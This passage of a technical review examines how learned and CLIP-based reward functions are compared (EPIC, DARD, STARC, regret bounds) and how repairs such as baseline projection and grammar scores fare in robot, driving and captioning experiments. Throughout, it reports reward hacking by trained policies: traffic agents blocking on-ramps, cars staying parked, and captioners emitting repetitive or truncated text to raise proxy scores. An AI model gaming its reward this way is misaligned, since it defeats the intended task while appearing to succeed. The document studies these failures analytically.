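For the four learned rewards, the distance predicted the return well. It separated the good rewards from the bad ones, including after the researchers moved the wall and trained new policies. Random coverage failed for Mirage, placing it closer to the true reward than any learned reward even though its policies were among the worst. Random actions rarely took the agent to the mirage, and an expert went there even less often (the distance under expert coverage was 0.00005). Mixed coverage worked because the expert actions took the agent around the wall and the random ones then made it stray.

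Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret. Let $\pi^*_R$ and $\pi^*_{\hat R}$ be the best policies for the true reward $R$ and the proxy $\hat R$, and let $G_R$ be the true return. Then

$$G_R(\pi^*_R) - G_R(\pi^*_{\hat R}) \le \frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

The norm $\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward. The constant $K$ measures how badly the coverage distribution underweights the transitions that the best policies make. For every transition and time step, $K$ times the transition's coverage weight must be at least the probability that either best policy makes that transition at that step.

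In the 1,000-state example, the coverage distribution gives the failure state a weight of 0.001 and the proxy's best policy is always in that state, so $K$ is at least 1,000. If the norm is the root mean square of the true reward, about 0.32, the bound is at least about $300/(1-\gamma)$. No policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the theorem's bound, though correct, does not rule out any possible loss in this example.

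With uniform coverage, $K$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. Leaving out implausible transitions makes $K$ smaller, but if the coverage omits a transition that one of the best policies makes, no finite $K$ works and there is no guarantee.

### Adding the environment's dynamics

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, including pairs that no action connects, because the same reward may later be used in an environment with different dynamics. This causes problems when the reward is a neural network trained only on real transitions. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward for such a jump is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC would include that value in its average.

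Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic transitions:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

$S'$ is now a state the agent could reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The last term can still include an impossible transition, because $S''$ may not be reachable from $S'$ in one step. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

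In a simulated robot-arm task, policies trained on a reward learned from labels averaged a return of 82.3, about the same as with the true reward. Policies trained on a reward learned from preferences averaged only 32.8. EPIC under random coverage ranked the two rewards in the wrong order, with a distance from the true reward of 0.182 for the label-based reward and 0.165 for the preference-based one. The DARD distances were 0.050 and 0.064, which is the right order, but the gap is small for such a large difference in return.

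A CLIP reward doesn't have the teleporting problem, because it scores each state separately and never sees the jump. A reward model that takes video or pairs of frames could have it. DARD still differs from plain correlation for a state-only reward, since two of its terms cancel and leave

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s') - \mathbb{E}[R(S') \mid s]$$

This is the reward in the state reached minus the average reward in the states the agent could have reached instead. It removes differences between distant parts of the environment and keeps only those between local choices. Because the comparison is local, noise in the reward model dominates it when neighbouring states have nearly the same reward, as with a smooth reward and small time steps, a weakness that Wulfe and colleagues report. Consecutive frames of a robot arm look almost identical, so DARD may suit CLIP rewards badly.

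Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the dynamics more fully. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances. One member starts from this canonical form:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, π is any fixed policy, such as random actions, and $V^\pi(s)$ is π's expected return from $s$. The result measures how much better or worse action $a$ is than π's usual choice, including all later consequences. DARD covers only one step around each transition.

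STARC also ignores how an action's reward is spread over chance outcomes. An action that gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has the same expected reward as one that always gives 0.5, so neither is better, but EPIC and DARD can treat them as different. After canonicalizing the two rewards, STARC divides each by its size and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

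In the 1,000-state example, suppose each action takes the agent straight to a state of its choice. With the usual Euclidean norm, the STARC distance is about 0.12 out of a maximum of 2. This is the EPIC distance on a different scale, so taking the dynamics into account doesn't by itself expose the reachable failure state. If the failure state is unreachable, the distance is exactly 0, because Skalse and colleagues remove unreachable states first. Using the largest single value instead of the Euclidean norm raises the distance for the reachable failure state from 0.12 to 1.11.

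### Two definitions of regret

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret as they define it. Both this result and the theorem by Gleave and colleagues are correct, although they seem to conflict, because the loss is measured relative to different quantities in each.

Gleave and colleagues compare the return lost by optimizing a proxy with the size of the reward function, while Skalse and colleagues compare it with the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can achieve. A delivery robot might have a true reward of 100 in dry weather and 0 in wet weather, plus 1 for holding the parcel upright. A proxy has the same weather term but subtracts 1 for holding the parcel upright. If dry weather and upright parcels each occur in half the states, independently of each other, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9998 and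 the EPIC distance is 0.01. The robot can't control the weather, so the best policy for the proxy never holds the parcel upright and loses 1 per step. That loss is small compared with the root-mean-square reward of about 71, but it equals the full gap between the best and worst policies.

Comparing the loss with the part of the reward the agent can control seems more useful for judging a policy. A loss of 1 per step is a complete failure at the task, however large the weather term is. STARC removes the weather term because no action affects it, and then gives the two rewards the maximum distance.

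The dispute over the lower bound also depends on definitions. Gleave and colleagues already pointed out that no reward distance can give a lower bound in arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and the regret is zero for any pair of rewards. STARC avoids this by fixing the environment first. In that environment, a large distance guarantees that two policies exist for which following the proxy's preference would cost a lot. It doesn't guarantee that training would find the bad one. EPIC gives up this kind of guarantee so that one distance can apply across environments. (Gleave is also an author of the STARC paper.)

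STARC's upper bound limits the regret, as a share of the controllable range, to $U$ times the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that a suitable constant $U$ exists for each finite environment and each STARC distance, but they don't give its value. In the 1,000-state example, the regret is the entire range and the Euclidean distance is 0.12, so $U$ must be at least 8.5. With a million states, it must be at least about 270. Without a value for $U$, a small STARC distance doesn't guarantee low regret.

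STARC tracked regret somewhat better than EPIC and DARD in experiments. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same norm. Norms based on the largest value, which would detect the lone failure state, may do badly in general. Combining two of them with EPIC's canonical form lowered the correlation with regret to 0.052.

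Estimating STARC from samples is harder in continuous environments. In a robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimates ranked the five test rewards in a sensible order, so they may still help to choose between repairs, but they can't be used to predict how much regret to expect.

### Why low error does not guarantee low regret

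Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem for average error in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has low error on its data but leads to a policy with high regret. Their results depend on whether the data or the error level is fixed first.

If a fixed data distribution gives every state and action a weight of at least $w$, and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error can't exceed $\varepsilon/w$ anywhere. A low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret. In the 1,000-state example, if the proxy is rescaled so that goals score 1 and ordinary failures score 0, the bad state scores 1.125 and the average error is about 0.0011. An average error below 0.0005 would have guaranteed that every goal outscored every failure, because no single error could then reach 0.5. With a million states,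 the average error would have to be 1,000 times lower than that.

No error level ε above zero is low enough to rule out a bad optimal policy for every dataset. Suppose a bad policy visits only states and actions whose total weight in the data is below ε. A proxy can give the maximum reward along that policy's path and equal the true reward everywhere else. Its average error, as a fraction of the reward's range, is then below ε, but the bad policy is optimal under the proxy. Such a policy exists whenever an environment has more than $1/\varepsilon$ ways to fail that share no states, because at least one of them must have a weight below ε, whatever data the researchers collect.

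Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems can persist even when training penalizes a policy for departing from a reference policy. These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward model can pass the test, but they don't establish how often a fine-tuned VLM passes it and is still harmful.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards over the states and actions visited by a reasonable base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy correlated with the true reward in all five of their environments, but a policy trained on the proxy did worse than the base policy in each one. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was minus the total commuting time. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps so that the motorway flowed freely, and the true reward fell from −2,280 under the base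 policy to −57,380.

They also prove a bound that combines the correlation with how far a policy has moved from the base policy. Let $J$ be the average true reward per step (with later steps discounted), $\hat J$ the same for the proxy, and σ and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

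The term $\chi^2$ is large when π often visits states that the base policy rarely visits. If the base policy visits all 1,000 states equally often, a policy that always stays in the failure state has $\chi^2 = 999$. The bound then allows the true reward to fall by at most 0.1001 per step, and it actually falls by 0.1, from the base policy's average to zero. So a correlation of 0.993 is compatible with complete failure when the policy moves far enough from the base policy. If the policy visits a state that the base policy never visits, the bound doesn't apply.

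Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that penalizes $\chi^2$. In the traffic simulation, the method raised the true reward to −1,150, better than the base policy's and close to the −930 from training on the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead considers every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and trains the policy to raise a pessimistic estimate of the policy's true improvement.

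Someone testing a repaired VLM reward can compute the correlation from a fixed dataset, but $\chi^2$ describes a particular policy. Judging how informative the correlation is therefore requires knowing which states a trained policy visits.

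## Baseline projection on a simulated humanoid

Baseline projection changes neither CLIP's weights nor its training data, so it is the easiest repair to try. Rocamonde and colleagues measured its effect on EPIC distance and trained policies with it, but on different tasks. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether reducing the distance improves the policy.

### What projection removes

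Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the text vector of the task description (the goal sentence), $\mathbf{b}$ that of the neutral description (the baseline sentence) and $\mathbf{s}$ the image vector, all scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. The reward is

$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\|^2$$

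where $\text{proj}_L\mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line closest to the image vector. The strength α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how far the image vector moves towards that point. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity, and at α = 1 the image vector lands on the line.

The gap between the image and the goal has a part along the line, of length $x$, and a part at right angles to it, of length $y$. In these terms,

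$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\,y^2\big)$$

Projection reduces the penalty for $y$ and leaves the penalty for $x$ unchanged. This helps if $y$ mostly reflects things like the background and $x$ mostly reflects the pose.

In an invented three-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for kneeling, the second for looking like a humanoid robot, and the third for the background. The goal vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the baseline vector is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), so the line between them is parallel to the first axis.

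| Picture | Image vector | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kneeling, cluttered background | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | 0.768 | 0.937 | 0.993 |
| Standing, plain background | (0, 1, 0) | 0.800 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Crouching, knees off the floor | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.872 | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| Robot mostly out of view | (0.60, 0, 0.80) | 0.360 | 0.840 | 1.000 |

Without projection, the standing robot outscores the kneeling one because of the clutter behind the kneeling robot. Projection corrects this at both strengths. It can't correct the crouch's score, because CLIP places the crouch exactly as far towards "kneeling" as the goal sentence. The crouch therefore outscores the real kneel in every column. Plain CLIP gives the last picture a low score because it hardly looks like a robot, but full projection introduces a new error by discarding that information along with the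 background.

Rocamonde and colleagues tune α because the line may leave out something relevant, and they found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1. The invented pictures show the same pattern. If all four count equally, the correlation with the true reward is 0.20 at α = 0, 0.42 at α = 0.5 and 0.30 at α = 1. But an agent that could hold any of these poses would crouch at both α = 0 and α = 0.5, so doubling the correlation wouldn't change its behavior. If the agent couldn't hold the crouch, it would stand at α = 0 and kneel at α = 0.5, and the repair would have worked.

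Tuning α has a limit, because every intermediate reward is a weighted average of the two extremes:

$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)^2 R_0 + \big(1-(1-\alpha)^2\big) R_1$$

If a failed state outscores a successful one at both α = 0 and α = 1, it also does so at every value of α in between.

Whether projection corrects a compositional error depends on the baseline. $R_1$ depends on the image only through $\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{b}$, the goal score minus the baseline score, and rises with this difference until the image passes the goal. In the invented cube scores from the first section, the right stack scored 0.30 for "a red cube on a blue cube" and the wrong stack scored 0.31. If the right and wrong stacks score 0.28 and 0.30 for the baseline "two cubes", the differences are 0.02 and 0.01, and full projection ranks the right stack higher. If both score 0.28 for the baseline,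 the wrong stack stays ahead. Projection can therefore cancel a general bias toward one picture only if the baseline scores also favor that picture.

### CartPole and MountainCar

In CartPole, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. In MountainCar, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Both tasks have a known true reward. Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the CLIP reward against the pole's angle and the car's position at several projection strengths.

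For CartPole, the reward peaked at the upright position at every projection strength α, and projection changed little. For MountainCar with its very plain standard graphics, the reward peaked in roughly the right place, but the rest of the curve was badly shaped. The researchers then gave the mountain and car realistic textures. With these, projection made the curve much smoother, and at higher α it resembled the slope of the hill.

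Policies trained on these rewards succeeded 100% of the time in CartPole and in the textured MountainCar for most values of α. In the plain MountainCar, the researchers could not train a successful policy, probably because the uneven reward curve gave the agent too little guidance toward the highest-scoring position. That position was about right, so the failure wasn't reward hacking. Checking only which state scores highest would not have revealed the problem with the curve.

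Success at "most" strengths doesn't show how much projection contributed, and CartPole hardly needed it. The textured MountainCar provides better evidence for projection because the smoother curve should make learning easier, but the paper doesn't list the success rate at each strength.

### Eight poses without projection

In the main experiment, which used a simulated humanoid robot, Rocamonde and colleagues wrote one sentence for each of eight poses and used the first wording they tried. They trained for 10 million steps with ViT-bigG-14, the largest publicly available CLIP model at the time.

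| Pose | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

All of these results used α = 0, so they show what the unrepaired score can do, but the researchers did change the pictures. With the simulator's original colours and camera, kneeling succeeded 36% of the time. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%.

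They suspect that standing on one leg is very hard or even impossible in this simulator because the robot's feet are round. Hands on hips and arms crossed both look much like ordinary standing, and they conjecture that CLIP can't distinguish such small differences in pose. This is plausible, but a success rate of 0% has two possible causes. CLIP may score ordinary standing at least as high as standing with crossed arms, in which case the reward is wrong. Or it may score crossed arms higher, but the agent never found the pose. Putting the robot into the correct pose by hand and comparing the scores would help to show which cause is responsible.

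One rater, who was also an author, watched 100 trajectories of 100 steps for each pose and counted a trajectory as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The criteria were fairly strict. Kneeling required both knees to touch the floor, and touching hands did not count as crossed arms. The researchers acknowledge that this basic protocol might be biased, and published videos of the agents so others could check.

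The trajectories came from the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 128,000 steps, or about 78 per run and over 300 per pose. This selection makes the success rates look better because it drops runs that learned little, so 100% doesn't mean that all four runs succeeded. It also makes the test harder, because if any run had found a failed pose with a higher CLIP reward than the real one, that checkpoint would have been selected. For five poses the selected checkpoint did the task, so no checkpoint had found a higher-scoring way to fail, though a longer search might still find one.

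In their abstract, Rocamonde and colleagues describe the rewards as "remarkably robust" when the model is large enough, but they leave robustness to optimization pressure for future work. To test it, they would have to track human-judged success as training continues and the CLIP reward rises, because a single checkpoint per pose can't show whether success peaked earlier and then fell.

### Kneeling, by distance and by success

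For kneeling, Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models of different sizes on both measures. The EPIC distance between the CLIP reward and human labels fell smoothly as the models got larger. Projection reduced this distance further at every size, and it helped the small models most.

The policies' success rate jumped from 0% with the three smaller models (RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14) to 100% with ViT-bigG-14, over two training runs per model. The distances did not indicate where between the last two models the change would come, and the researchers say that this point is hard to predict.

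The paper gives α = 0 for the plot of distance against model size but no value for the success rates. The main kneeling result used α = 0 and the largest of these models, so the runs behind the success rates probably used α = 0 too. If so, the paper reports each model's success rate only without projection. The most informative experiment would have been to train a policy on the ViT-H-14 reward with projection. If projection had brought that model's distance close to ViT-bigG-14's and the robot had then learned to kneel, the improvement on labelled pictures would have carried over to a policy.

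The researchers consider EPIC distance a useful proxy for policy performance. Their kneeling data support this only weakly. Only one of the four models succeeded, and although it had the lowest distance, there was a one-in-four chance of that happening by luck. In an appendix, the researchers go further and state that, for a task with goal and non-goal states, the quality of the best policy "depends entirely on the Pearson correlation". The 1,000-state example in the previous section contradicts this, because the outcome there also depended on which states the agent could reach.

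The choice of pictures also limits the comparison. All of them came from checkpoints of the training run with the highest reward, which used the largest model, and an author labelled each one as kneeling or not. The coverage distribution is therefore the set of poses that one successful agent passed through while learning. An agent trained on RN50 would probably have ended up in other poses, and RN50's distance would not reflect any false positives it found there. The smaller models failed anyway, so a better set of pictures might have shown a larger gap between them and ViT-bigG-14.

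### Training with projection on the hard poses

Rocamonde and colleagues trained humanoid policies with projection only on the three poses that had not reached 100%. They tried projection strengths α = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a human rated the results as before. At 0.2 the results were about the same as without projection, and at higher strengths they were worse.

They suggest that projection may help small CLIP models more than large ones, which would fit the EPIC results for kneeling, or that it may improve the reward too little to show up in the trained agents. They could not investigate further because of the cost of human evaluation.

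Neither explanation accounts for the decline at higher strengths, but the weighted average above gives one possible reason. At α = 0.2 the plain cosine still has 64% of the weight, but at α = 0.6 it has only 16%, so the result depends mostly on whether the line captures the intended pose. The goal sentence was "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" and the baseline was "a humanoid robot", so the difference between them includes standing up as well as the position of the hands. A robot that is only standing may already be far along the line, and projection also discards other details that might have shown where its hands were. "A humanoid robot standing up" would have been a more specific baseline, but the researchers used "a humanoid robot" for all eight poses.

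These three poses are also poor tests of whether projection helps. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible, and removing the background won't help if CLIP can't detect whether the arms are crossed. The five poses that already succeeded had a 100% success rate, so projection couldn't improve it. Projection had the most potential to help with smaller models and unrealistic pictures, but the humanoid experiments include no policy trained with projection in either setting.

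None of the tasks required CLIP to distinguish scenes with the same objects but different relations or colours. The hands-on-hips task comes closest, since it depends on where one part of the body is relative to another, and projection did not improve performance on it.

### Later tests in simulated driving

In *VLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) trained agents to drive in the CARLA simulator and compared their own method with others, including projection. For projection, the baseline sentence was "a car" and the goal sentence was "a car is driving safely". They trained another agent on the plain CLIP similarity between each picture and a goal sentence, a reward adapted from the earlier method RoboCLIP. Each agent trained for a million steps in a small town with 20 other vehicles and was tested on ten routes.

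In Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, largely the same group retrained all the methods from scratch in heavier traffic, with pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. In that study the plain similarity was an average over each episode. These are the test results, averaged over three training runs:

| Study | Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Distance per episode (m) | Routes completed successfully |
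| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *VLM-RL* | Projection | 0.20 | 35.9 | 0% |
| *VLM-RL* | Plain similarity | 0.44 | 146.3 | 0% |
| *DriveVLM-RL* | Projection | 0.08 | 3.6 | 0% |
| *DriveVLM-RL* | Plain similarity | 0.13 | 3.5 | 0% |

The cars trained with projection hardly moved. In the 2026 study they had no collisions at all in testing, which would look like excellent safety if the researchers had measured nothing else. (*DriveMind*, by Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), also lists a result for projection in CARLA, but its figures match those in *VLM-RL* down to the standard deviations, so it doesn't count as a separate test.)

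This may be reward hacking, since a parked car on a clear road could easily match "a car is driving safely", or the agent may have failed to learn. Confirming reward hacking would require evidence that the projected reward rose during training while the car stayed where it was, but the published comparisons cover driving performance, not the reward.

The rules for ending an episode may have made standing still more attractive. An episode ended if the car hit something, strayed more than 3 metres from the centre of the lane, or stayed below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds. If every picture earns a positive reward, an untrained agent that drives off and soon crashes loses all the later rewards, while one that stays parked collects them for 90 seconds. Projection could strengthen this effect, even if it ranks the pictures in the same order, because it raises all the scores. In the invented example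 above, the scores range from 0.36 to 0.87 at α = 0 and from 0.82 to 1 at α = 1.

Plain similarity also scored 0%, so the failure isn't specific to projection. In *VLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues tested a third CLIP reward, LORD, which penalizes similarity to an undesired scene such as a collision. Its success rate was also 0%, but adding a reward for speed raised it to 67%. The full reward in *DriveMind* combined CLIP scores with measurements of the car's speed, lane position, heading and stability, and reached 97%. When Wasif and colleagues removed those measurements, success fell to 0%. Huang and colleagues included such measurements in their own method but not in the projection reward they compared it with. Their comparison therefore shows that projection alone wasn't enough for driving, but not how well it would have done with those measurements.

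Part of the problem is that a single image doesn't show motion. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a humanoid told to run learns to repeat the one pose that looks most like running, instead of alternating its legs, because that pose gets the highest image-text score. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model judging each image separately can't be expected to teach speed, or in some cases direction. Both papers use video models to address this. Projection can't supply the missing information because it also scores one image at a time. This hardly matters for kneeling, since the task is to reach one pose and hold it.

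## Repaired CLIP rewards in image captioning

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers repaired CLIP's score in three ways for use as a reward in image captioning, and trained a captioner on each version. For one repair, PAC-S++, they also measured how well the reward agrees with human ratings of fixed captions. PAC-S++ therefore has both a static test and a trained policy for the same task, a combination the humanoid experiments with projection lacked.

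### Self-critical training

A captioner is a policy whose actions are words. Given an image and the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. It first learns by imitation, predicting the next word of captions that people wrote. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) added a reinforcement learning stage in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. The captioner writes a whole caption $c$ for image $I$ and gets a reward $R(I,c)$ at the end. It also writes a comparison caption $\hat c$ by always taking the likeliest next word. Training then changes the captioner's parameters θ in the direction

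$$\big(R(I,c) - R(I,\hat c)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid I)$$

where $\pi_\theta(c \mid I)$ is the probability of writing $c$. If $c$ earns more than the comparison caption, it becomes more likely, and if it earns less, it becomes less likely. Some later papers replace the comparison caption's reward with the average reward of several captions for the same image.

Rennie and colleagues used CIDEr as the reward. CIDEr compares the words and short phrases in a caption with those in several human-written reference captions, and gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset. Their method raised the best CIDEr score on the official test for COCO, a dataset of everyday photos, from 104.9 to 114.7.

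Both captions in the formula describe the same image, so a reward's general preference for that image cancels out, but its preference for certain wording does not. Teaching CLIP to prefer natural-sounding text may therefore be most of what captioning requires, even though it doesn't help a robot with a fixed instruction.

### A grammar score for the plain CLIP reward

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* replaced the CIDEr reward with CLIP-S, the scaled cosine similarity between image and caption, which needs no reference captions. The researchers trained by imitation for 15 epochs (passes over the data) and then on each reward for 25 more.

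To repair CLIP-S, they took human captions and damaged them by repeating, removing, inserting, replacing or shuffling words. They added a small network that reads CLIP's text vector and outputs $g(c)$, the probability that the caption is grammatical. The network and CLIP's text encoder trained together on the usual CLIP loss plus a grammar loss, while the image encoder stayed fixed. The repaired reward is

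$$R(I,c) = 2\,\text{CLIP-S}(I,c) + g(c)$$

These are the results on COCO:

| Reward | CIDEr | Retrieval R@1 (%) | CIDEr, detailed references | Relation words found (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (imitation only) | 110.3 | 21.8 | 13.5 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9 | 12.8 | 22.4 |
| Plain CLIP-S | 11.2 | 42.5 | 13.9 | 24.9 |
| CIDEr and CLIP-S | 124.6 | 24.4 | 13.0 | 21.7 |
| CLIP-S and grammar score | 71.0 | 35.8 | 19.3 | 27.5 |

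(The last two columns come from FineCapEval, a set of 1,000 images for which annotators wrote longer captions and separate phrases for relations.)

R@1 is the percentage of captions for which a CLIP model ranks the right image first. Training on plain CLIP-S nearly doubled it, to well above the 29.5% for human captions. The CLIP-S captions contained real detail that the others lacked. For a photo of cyclists, the CIDEr-trained policy mentioned only people riding bikes down a city street, whereas the CLIP-S policy mentioned a restaurant, a blue advertisement and a red brick building. But the CLIP-S caption ended in "motion stance p". R@1 can't detect this failure because the retrieval model is also CLIP and has the same weakness.

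The grammar score removed most of the repeated words, and a rough calculation shows why. The captions averaged a CLIP-S of 0.860 under the plain reward and 0.793 under the repaired one. Doubled, that difference is 0.13, while the grammar score can lower the reward by up to 1. Broken grammar therefore doesn't pay as long as $g$ recognizes it. (Those averages come from standard CLIP, and the fine-tuned encoder may score the captions somewhat differently.)

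However, $g$ depends only on the text, so it can't detect a wrong relation in a fluent caption. For a photo of a man riding a bicycle beside a train, the repaired policy generated "a person walking on a bike next to a red passenger train".

The score in the relation column rises from 19.8% to 27.5%, but it counts words without regard to their order, so a caption gets credit for "holding" no matter who holds what. The code in the paper's appendix also searches for each word as a string of letters anywhere in the caption, so a caption containing "motion" gets credit for "on".

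Human raters saw much less improvement. They compared the repaired policy's captions with those of the imitation-only captioner on 50 images, with ten raters for each question:

| Which caption is better on | Repaired reward (%) | Imitation only (%) | Tie (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality | 49.0 | 41.8 | 9.2 |
| Background | 52.8 | 35.0 | 12.2 |
| Objects | 52.0 | 36.6 | 11.4 |
| Attributes | 57.2 | 36.8 | 6.0 |
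| Relations | 44.6 | 44.2 | 11.2 |

The paper reports that raters strongly preferred the repaired reward's captions on all criteria. That claim is fair for attributes but not for relations. With about 500 judgments per row, the standard error of the gap between the two captioners is about 4 points, even if every judgment is independent. The overall lead of 7.2 points is less than twice that, and the 0.4-point lead on relations could easily be chance. The result doesn't rule out a modest improvement on relations, but it gives no evidence of one. Raters did not compare the repaired reward's captions with those from plain CLIP-S, so the evidence that the repair worked comes from automatic scores and sample captions.

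### Whether a lower CIDEr means worse captions

Part of the fall in CIDEr from 110.3 to 11.2 comes from how the metric works. CIDEr doesn't use the image, so a caption that correctly mentions a blue sign loses points if none of the references mentions it. In the table above, plain CLIP-S does about as well as imitation (13.9 against 13.5) when the references are more detailed.

*Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024) scored one of the five human captions for each COCO photo as if a model had written it. The human captions got a CIDEr of 87.6, below the 97.2 of Show and Tell, a captioner from 2015. ShareGPT4V, a newer model that writes long descriptions, got 0.0.

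Policies can exploit CIDEr too. When Sarto and colleagues trained a captioner with CIDEr as the reward, its CIDEr score rose from 112.4 to 129.6, but 24.7% of its captions ended in a preposition, conjunction or determiner, up from 0.3%. One caption read "A street sign on the side of a."

CIDEr is also poor at detecting compositional errors. "A red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" share every word, every two-word phrase and three of their five three-word phrases. A caption with the cubes the wrong way round would therefore still get a good score. *CapProbe* (2026) argues more generally that metrics based on matching phrases cannot evaluate whether relations are accurate.

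CIDEr and CLIP's score are both poor guides to the quality of long captions. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected over 6,000 human comparisons of detailed captions written by 14 models and by people. The rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.279 for CIDEr and −0.574 for CLIP's score, so both tended to rank worse models higher. On short captions like those in COCO, both correlate positively with human ratings, CLIP's score more strongly.

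A CIDEr score near zero together with many repeated words is good evidence that a captioner has broken down. A fall in CIDEr from 112 to 81 is weak evidence of a problem, since human captions score 87.6. The number of repeated words is a narrower measure but easier to interpret, because few correct captions need to repeat "area" or "setting".

### A reward that agrees better with human ratings

Sarto and colleagues build the PAC-S++ reward by training CLIP on more and cleaner matching image-caption pairs, with no deliberately wrong captions. A captioning model writes an extra caption for each COCO photo, and an image generator makes an extra picture for each COCO caption. They then train CLIP on the original pairs and, with less weight, on pairs that contain one generated item. CLIP's original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only small matrices added to each layer.

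The static results improved on every image benchmark. On Flickr8k-Expert, where experts rated about 17,000 image-caption pairs from 1 to 4, the rank correlation with the ratings (multiplied by 100) rose from 51.2 to 54.5. Most of that gain came from fine-tuning on ordinary COCO pairs, which alone raised the correlation to 53.9. On FOIL, where one of two captions contains a wrong noun, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 90.2%.

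Sarto and colleagues then trained captioners for one epoch on each reward. The captioners below used image features from ViT-B/32, a mid-sized CLIP model. "With references" means the reward also includes the caption's similarity to the closest human caption.

| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption | Captions with a bad ending (%) | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (imitation only) | 112.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.755 | 0.712 |
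| Plain CLIP-S | 1.1 | 12.2 | 99.2 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| PAC-S++ | 36.3 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 0.813 | 0.755 |
| CLIP-S with references | 92.5 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.799 | 0.735 |
| PAC-S++ with references | 109.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.784 | 0.740 |

The repair almost eliminated bad endings and cut repeated words by more than half. But the PAC-S++ policy still repeated over three times as many words as the captioner it started from. Its proxy reward rose from 0.712 to 0.755 while its captions became more repetitive, so this is still reward hacking, though milder. Sample captions from policies trained on PAC-S++ also contained relational errors, such as placing a plane "between" two buildings when it was flying behind them.

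The last column shows that researchers could have detected the problem before training. PAC-S++, the repaired reward, still scored the broken captions from the plain CLIP-S policy higher on average (0.744) than the fluent captions from imitation (0.712). The Flickr8k-Expert test couldn't reveal this, because its captions don't come from policies trained to maximize CLIP's score. Scoring an earlier policy's captions with a new reward takes very little compute and would be a useful addition to the static tests.

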